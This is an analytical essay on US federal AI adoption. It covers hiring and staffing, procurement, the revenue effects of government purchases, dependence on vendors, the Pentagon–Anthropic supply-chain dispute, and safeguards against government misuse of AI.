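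In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes the agency's chief information officer saying that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. A critic at the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool which summarises candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job. The critic's argument is stronger, because an official with 400 applications and a ranked list is going to read the top of the list, and the exemption relies on the kind of human review that research cited by Vaintrob found staff often could not provide.

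Each agency's Chief AI Officer also has a conflict of interest, because the officer must promote adoption but may waive safeguards for a particular system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB requires a written justification and a public summary of each waiver, and the officer cannot delegate the decision, but people whose job is to promote AI probably won't be the strictest judges of it.

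### Staff

Staff matter to every measure above, and here the government has gone backwards. The Biden administration began an AI hiring surge that it expected to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024, and it planned to add another 500 over the following year. Brookings counts 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. The workforce cuts of 2025 then put many of the recent AI hires at risk, because new employees are the easiest to dismiss and probation can last up to three years at some agencies. Nobody knows how many of these hires left. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise.

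The administration's main answer is the US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, which brings technologists into agencies for up to two years. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the planned cohort size as 1,000 and reports over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. A full cohort would be larger than the whole 2024 surge was meant to be. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, attributes the difficulty of permanent hiring to pay. Ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, while it puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

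Two years in the Tech Force is long enough to build something useful, but hardly long enough to learn how an agency works and then maintain what was built. Brookings argues that fixed-term staff need to work with career technologists who know the purchasing rules and retain the knowledge when a cohort leaves. Permanent staff also have to supervise contractors, who already worked on 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. On Vaintrob's scoring, the Tech Force is clearly good for adoption, but it is good for safety only if agencies have these permanent staff.

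Dickens doubted that more technical staff would help. He argued that engineers are on average keener on AI progress and less keen on regulating it, so perhaps the government should have fewer of them in powerful positions. Vaintrob replied that without its own experts the government would have to trust outsiders to test models and advise it on policy. Her answer is more convincing for testing jobs, where wrong results can be checked. For jobs that set policy, Dickens's argument is a good reason to be careful about whom to hire, but a weak reason to leave the posts empty.

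### Two plans in case adoption fails

Vaintrob thinks slow adoption is likely enough that people outside government should prepare for it. In one scenario, which she calls state capacity collapse, the federal government is too weak to deal with advanced AI. She suggests building substitutes: independent auditors who could test models with or without federal authority, rules that companies adopt among themselves, and institutions in US states or in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands. People could also work on safety directly with AI companies, or put more effort into technical solutions that need no regulator.

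These substitutes can produce knowledge, but they mostly can't compel anyone to act. An independent auditor can find a dangerous flaw only in a model that the company agrees to hand over. When the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic's models restricted in June 2026, the models went offline, and no private auditor could have made that happen. Foreign and state governments have legal powers, but a company can resist or avoid those more easily than the federal government's.

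Her other plan is for agencies adopting AI in a rush. Outside experts would form standby teams that agencies could borrow at short notice under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. They would also prepare testing and monitoring tools, training for officials, and instructions for installing AI quickly while keeping the most important precautions. Someone would keep testing the leading products so that agencies buying in a hurry would have advice ready.

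A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, objected that agencies would still have to adopt any tool that outsiders prepared. Officials at several levels would need to approve it, someone would have to buy it, and staff would need training. Those steps might take as long as having the government build its own tool.

This is a strong objection to holding a finished tool in reserve, but a weaker one to preparing advice, since an official can read a list of products to avoid on the day it arrives. An agency could approve a tool and test it in a small trial before the crisis, but that would turn the contingency plan into ordinary adoption work, which needs a willing agency now. The standby teams have a similar problem. The personnel law mainly covers universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, so an agency could not simply use it to borrow engineers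 from an AI company. The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members could keep their private jobs and serve up to 130 days a year. That is quite close to what Vaintrob had in mind, and it would also let the government know the people in advance.

### Who is "we"?

The same LessWrong reader liked many of the recommendations but complained that the essay repeatedly uses "we should" without identifying "we". The reader suspected that most people could do little to streamline federal purchasing unless they worked high up in the administration.

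The complaint is fair, because OMB and GSA write the purchasing rules, Congress funds NIST and the modernisation fund, and vendors decide whether to seek approval. Anyone else has to join, advise or build something for one of them. Vaintrob does not offer career advice, so the table separates her recommendations from what a reader might infer.

| Path | What Vaintrob recommends | What a reader might infer |
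|---|---|---|
| Technical work in government | More technical staff, and help for key agencies such as NIST and OMB | Apply for a permanent post, or use the Tech Force as a way in |
| Secondment | Standby experts whom agencies can borrow | Work first at a university or nonprofit that can lend staff |
| Think-tank research | She hoped researchers with government experience would develop her ideas | Study one agency's needs in detail |
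| Product building | Build tools for agencies and take them through authorisation | Serve small agencies that big vendors neglect |
| Independent auditing | Auditors who could substitute for federal testers | Join an outside testing group before any crisis |

Her other key agencies include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical networks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NIST's testing centre seems the best fit for her argument about competence, but it is tiny and has little money for hiring. Secondment could partly solve this, because the lending organisation can pay part of the salary. Chief AI Officer posts carry more influence than any of these jobs, but few readers are senior enough to apply for them.

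When a reader asked about products, Vaintrob said she was "pretty out of [her] depth". She guessed that low-budget agencies such as NIST were the most poorly served, but added that it might be hard to know what NIST needs without working there.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, has published related advice in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi 2025). Qureshi wants perhaps a few hundred more people to work on AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and similar tasks. Most of the suggested work is building the tools, and helping institutions use them is one of several other options. Qureshi suggests joining a government agency mainly as preparation for people who can't do the direct work yet, while Vaintrob puts much more weight on the agencies. Their views are not independent, since Qureshi thanks Vaintrob for input and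 draws heavily on another Forethought article.

Zershaaneh Qureshi is also more cautious, describing the field as immature, with few advertised jobs, and suited to people who can cope with ambiguity. In a post announcing the article, Qureshi adds that readers might do even more good in one of 80,000 Hours' top problem areas. That caution seems right for government adoption too, where someone poorly suited to the work could lose two years to bureaucratic delays.

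### Is the work neglected?

One commenter questioned Vaintrob's claim that government adoption is neglected, and doubted that it would rank near the top on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the three tests effective altruists use to compare causes. The commenter pointed out that plenty of people already want an efficient government, and that many of the recommendations would simply make the government more capable in general.

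Vaintrob agreed that she was unsure how the area ranked, and said she was not recommending that a large funder hire someone to make grants in it. But she suspected that few people who care about efficiency expect AI to transform the world soon, and thought they would act differently if they did. She compared this with respiratory disease. Everyone would like fewer colds, but someone worried about an engineered pandemic has extra reasons to pay for better masks, so the world probably spends too little on them.

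The general push for adoption is not neglected, since three administrations have made it a priority. In the White House (2025) announcement published with the OMB memos, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, complained of a "widening gap" in adoption and blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Vaintrob's narrower claim of neglect has also weakened. The America First Policy Institute wants more money and legal authority for NIST's testing centre, security guidance for AI agents, and government offices that forecast where AI is going. Its reasons have more to do with winning an AI race than with preventing extinction, but much of its list resembles the essay's recommendations.

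Less attractive work remains neglected. The White House has every reason to announce faster approvals, but much less reason to pay for permanent staff who will find fault with the products. It also has less reason to check whether "high-impact" safeguards work, help agencies with under a thousand employees, or settle before a crisis who would lend which experts to whom. Someone who accepts Vaintrob's argument would probably contribute more by working on these problems than by joining the campaign for faster purchasing, which the president, the vendors and most of the think tanks already support.

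## Whether government adoption speeds up AI or makes the state dependent on its suppliers

Careful purchasing and good staff would not satisfy everyone who worries about government adoption. Dickens also thought that agencies buying AI would make dangerous systems arrive sooner, and that agencies relying on AI companies would be lenient with those companies.

### Government money and timelines

Dickens argued that when agencies pay AI companies for language models, they raise the companies' revenue, which shortens timelines. Very powerful AI would then arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. He applied this argument to most of the essay's advice about buying AI, and asked how faster procurement could avoid this effect.

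Vaintrob replied that government purchases are not a major factor because private customers and private investment dominate. She expected faster procurement to have a fairly small effect on AI timelines, which the benefits would outweigh. She thought government hiring might even slow AI development, because better-paid government jobs could draw people out of frontier AI companies. That seems unlikely to matter much while the companies pay more than twice the federal salary cap.

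Vaintrob gave no figures, but a rough estimate is now possible. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI had received an award with the same ceiling a month earlier. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026.

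A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual orders can fall far short of it. In March 2026, when Anthropic sued the government, its executives forecast more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to a Reuters report on the court filings carried by The Standard (*Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). They put existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's total revenue as $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $67.2 billion a year.

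| Measure | Kind of figure | Calculation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Pentagon awards, used up in one year | Ceiling | $0.4bn ÷ $100bn | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's Pentagon contracts | Company forecast | $0.15bn ÷ $67.2bn | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's whole public-sector business | Company forecast | $0.5bn ÷ $67.2bn | 0.7% |
| The same business, doubled to allow for OpenAI | Guess | $1bn ÷ $100bn | 1% |

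None of this is money that agencies have paid. The $1 deals that both companies signed with GSA add almost nothing. Anthropic's executives gave their forecast while the government was cutting the company off, and it may include customers outside the federal government. But agencies also pay for models indirectly, through contractors and cloud companies. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that no single customer brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but that figure could miss these indirect payments.

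Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, a company that lost 1% of its revenue would make it up in about two and a half days. If the true federal share were 5%, it would take under two weeks. Growth will slow at some point, and at 10% a quarter, making up the 1% would take about ten days. These figures probably overstate how much federal revenue speeds up AI, since they assume that AI progress moves in step with revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, so half a billion dollars from the public sector doesn't determine how large a model it can train.

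Vaintrob is right about revenue by a wide margin. But her essay mentions two other ways adoption could speed up AI, and the government's small share of revenue doesn't rule out either.

One way government adoption could speed up AI is by encouraging investment, since investors and other customers may take a government's choice of AI as a sign that the technology is safe to commit to. The best evidence comes from the opposite case, the administration's blacklisting of Anthropic in early 2026. The company's chief financial officer estimated that the decision could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" that year and make raising money more expensive. Even $2 billion would be thirteen times the Pentagon business at stake. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers wrote to the company with concerns.

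These estimates are likely too high, because Anthropic was trying to convince a judge that it had suffered serious harm. Its revenue also kept growing very fast. More importantly for timelines, much of the lost business may have gone to other AI companies. In a project for the Food and Drug Administration, one partner replaced Claude, Anthropic's model, with a rival's, which moved money within the industry without slowing it down. Government approval of one company's product should likewise move money between companies without speeding up the industry. A signal that the whole government is committed to AI could attract new money, but three administrations have already sent that signal, and a few people helping NIST buy better tools would hardly add to it.

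The other is the international race that the essay lists among the risks of adoption. Spending is a poor measure of this risk, because a cheap system that picks military targets could alarm a rival far more than an expensive one that answers tax questions. Vaintrob advises against concentrating on military uses and suggests looking for uses of AI that benefit several countries. But federal AI spending has been concentrated in the military, which has already used AI in war. Following her advice and adopting AI mostly for civilian work would do little to either raise or calm a rival's fears. No one knows how much faster other countries would move in response, since they have their own reasons to automate.

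### Why dependence could weaken regulation

Suppose an agency uses one company's model to process benefit claims. Over a few years, the agency shuts down its old process, its staff forget how to do the work by hand, and it builds its software around the way the model behaves. Then testers find that the model is dangerous. Anyone who wants to take it off the market now has to explain who will process the claims. Officials may decide that the danger is tolerable, even without any lobbying from the company.

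Dickens called this "a very bad incentive." If Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, he argued, the government would be less likely to ban it because its own work depends on it. Vaintrob also uses Microsoft as an example. A footnote in *The AI Adoption Gap* puts the company's share of government office software at around 85% and describes it as unusually insulated from accountability, even though Chinese government hackers and others have repeatedly broken into its systems. Dickens complained that Vaintrob had missed that AI companies could end up in the same position. This is a little unfair, because she gives the example in a passage about that possibility, but he is right that it supports his side at least as well as hers.

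Another participant thought that a government that uses Office probably understands Office's faults better. The participant also expected agencies to use AI that was a few years old and fairly harmless, which now looks wrong given how quickly agencies got GPT-5.6.

Vaintrob replied to Dickens that avoiding AI would not keep the government independent. She expects AI companies' influence to be much worse if the government has no expertise of its own or works with only one company. Skilled staff can judge a product and find another, and several suppliers can compete for the work. This is also why she prefers to start early, while there are still several frontier companies. Dickens objected that governments make laws and companies don't, so bargaining power shouldn't matter. She answered that she meant bargaining power as a customer, and that the US government may already make policy concessions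 to defence companies such as Lockheed Martin because it needs them.

Her reply works well against the power of a single company but less well against that of the whole industry. An agency with three suppliers can manage without one, but a rule that delayed every frontier model would affect all three, and officials would have as much reason to oppose it as if they had only one supplier. In-house skill helps a bit more, because staff who understand the work can maintain a manual fallback. Vaintrob recommends backup systems with qualified people ready to step in, which is probably her best answer to Dickens, though she lists it under system failures.

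The government is not especially close to having such skill. Contractors worked on 72% of deployed AI uses, but only about half of projects not yet in use. Brookings says this may be because agencies are getting better at building their own tools, or because they build prototypes that never reach full use. For most uses, the inventory doesn't record who developed them. A contractor is also not necessarily the company that made the model, and a contractor that can work with different models may even make switching easier.

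### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control.

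The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work while the limits were in force, but in autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

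On 24 February 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. As the court later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the law applied only to the use of Claude in defence contracts.

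The courts have disagreed about the label. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The court also noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

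In September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

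Replacing Claude took time. Hegseth said the military would stop using it "immediately" but allowed six months to phase it out. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was using it to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. By mid-June, three and a half months after the ban, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. It also said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). Civilian agencies had to stop using Claude too, though they were not involved in the dispute.

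The government had more power than the company. It could threaten Anthropic's business with other customers, while Anthropic could only decline to sign and offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which it did repeatedly. This counts against the simplest version of Dickens's fear, because the government was willing to act against a supplier even while using that supplier's product in a war.

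The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, which illustrates Vaintrob's point about having several suppliers. With only one, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, do without AI, or try to seize the model. The six-month phase-out suggests that it depended on Claude more than its public statements implied.

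But the Pentagon was trying to remove limits on its own use of AI, so the case is little evidence about Dickens's worry that officials would refuse to impose limits on AI companies. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, and a rule that restricted them all would presumably hurt it as much as before. Even the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June affected a company that the government was already moving away from.

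A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended the Pentagon by arguing that nobody elected Amodei and that Lockheed doesn't choose military targets. The worry is reasonable, because if every AI company insisted on the same terms, they would in effect be making military policy. But one company refusing one kind of work is far from that, since the Pentagon could go elsewhere, and did. The commentary also claimed that the uses Anthropic refused were already illegal. That is too strong for autonomous weapons, where the main rule is a directive that the Pentagon issued and could withdraw.

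Competition among suppliers stops a company from using its position to escape oversight, but it also lets a government drop a company that objects to its actions, a drawback Vaintrob doesn't discuss. She suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate AI companies, so that suppliers can't use their position to get favourable rules. The Anthropic case gives a second reason to separate them, which is to make it harder for regulators to punish a company for what it said as a supplier.

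### When the government is the danger

This bears on Dickens's point that a more effective government can also do more harm. Vaintrob left that risk out of scope, though her footnote concedes that even well-implemented automation "could enable persistent and very harmful government decisions". The omission is a large one, because better adoption makes this danger worse while reducing most of the others in her essay.

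In the discussion she also pointed to the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. If they are right, it matters a lot which institutions get AI. Some of the essay's examples would strengthen oversight, such as a system that reports signs of corruption to congressional committees, but most of its recommendations strengthen the executive branch.

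Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from July 2026, argues that governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse or stall. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. An army or police force that relied on obedient AI would lose this protection. Making the AI more reliably obedient would not help, since the person giving the orders may be the one staging the coup. The post considers this risk about as important as the risk from AI with the wrong goals, with far fewer people working on it.

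AI companies can't do much to prevent such abuse, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The court's findings about Claude support this. Forethought therefore wants comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI, which would count as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a special court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers in secret programmes could talk to Congress more easily. Legislators and judges would use more AI themselves, helped by training, custom tools and technical experts on loan.

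Logs are an advantage of AI over human officials, whose conversations mostly go unrecorded. But a log helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it and act in time, whereas a soldier who refuses an order stops it immediately. The closest substitute for that refusal among Forethought's ideas is "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal instructions. This is compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, but someone has to decide what is lawful. A government that treats a supplier's influence over its model as a security risk is also unlikely to welcome a model trained to refuse instructions.

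Giving Congress and the courts more AI fits Vaintrob's argument better than anything else in the post, because this kind of adoption would also help check the executive. But they would need to buy it independently of the executive. GSA, whose 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered all three branches, answers to the president.

Forethought considered the politics promising, partly because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and might soon be controlled by the other party. Democrats have since won both houses and will take over in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Hearings are much easier to get than new laws, which would still need the president's signature.

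The post concedes that some of its rules may slow adoption, and that this matters because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. These should be easy enough to find for a system that drafts letters or sorts benefit claims. It will be harder for autonomous weapons, where Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise their use and limiting how much force one person can command. Those rules would slow the military down where it most wants speed, which is also where a coup would be most dangerous.
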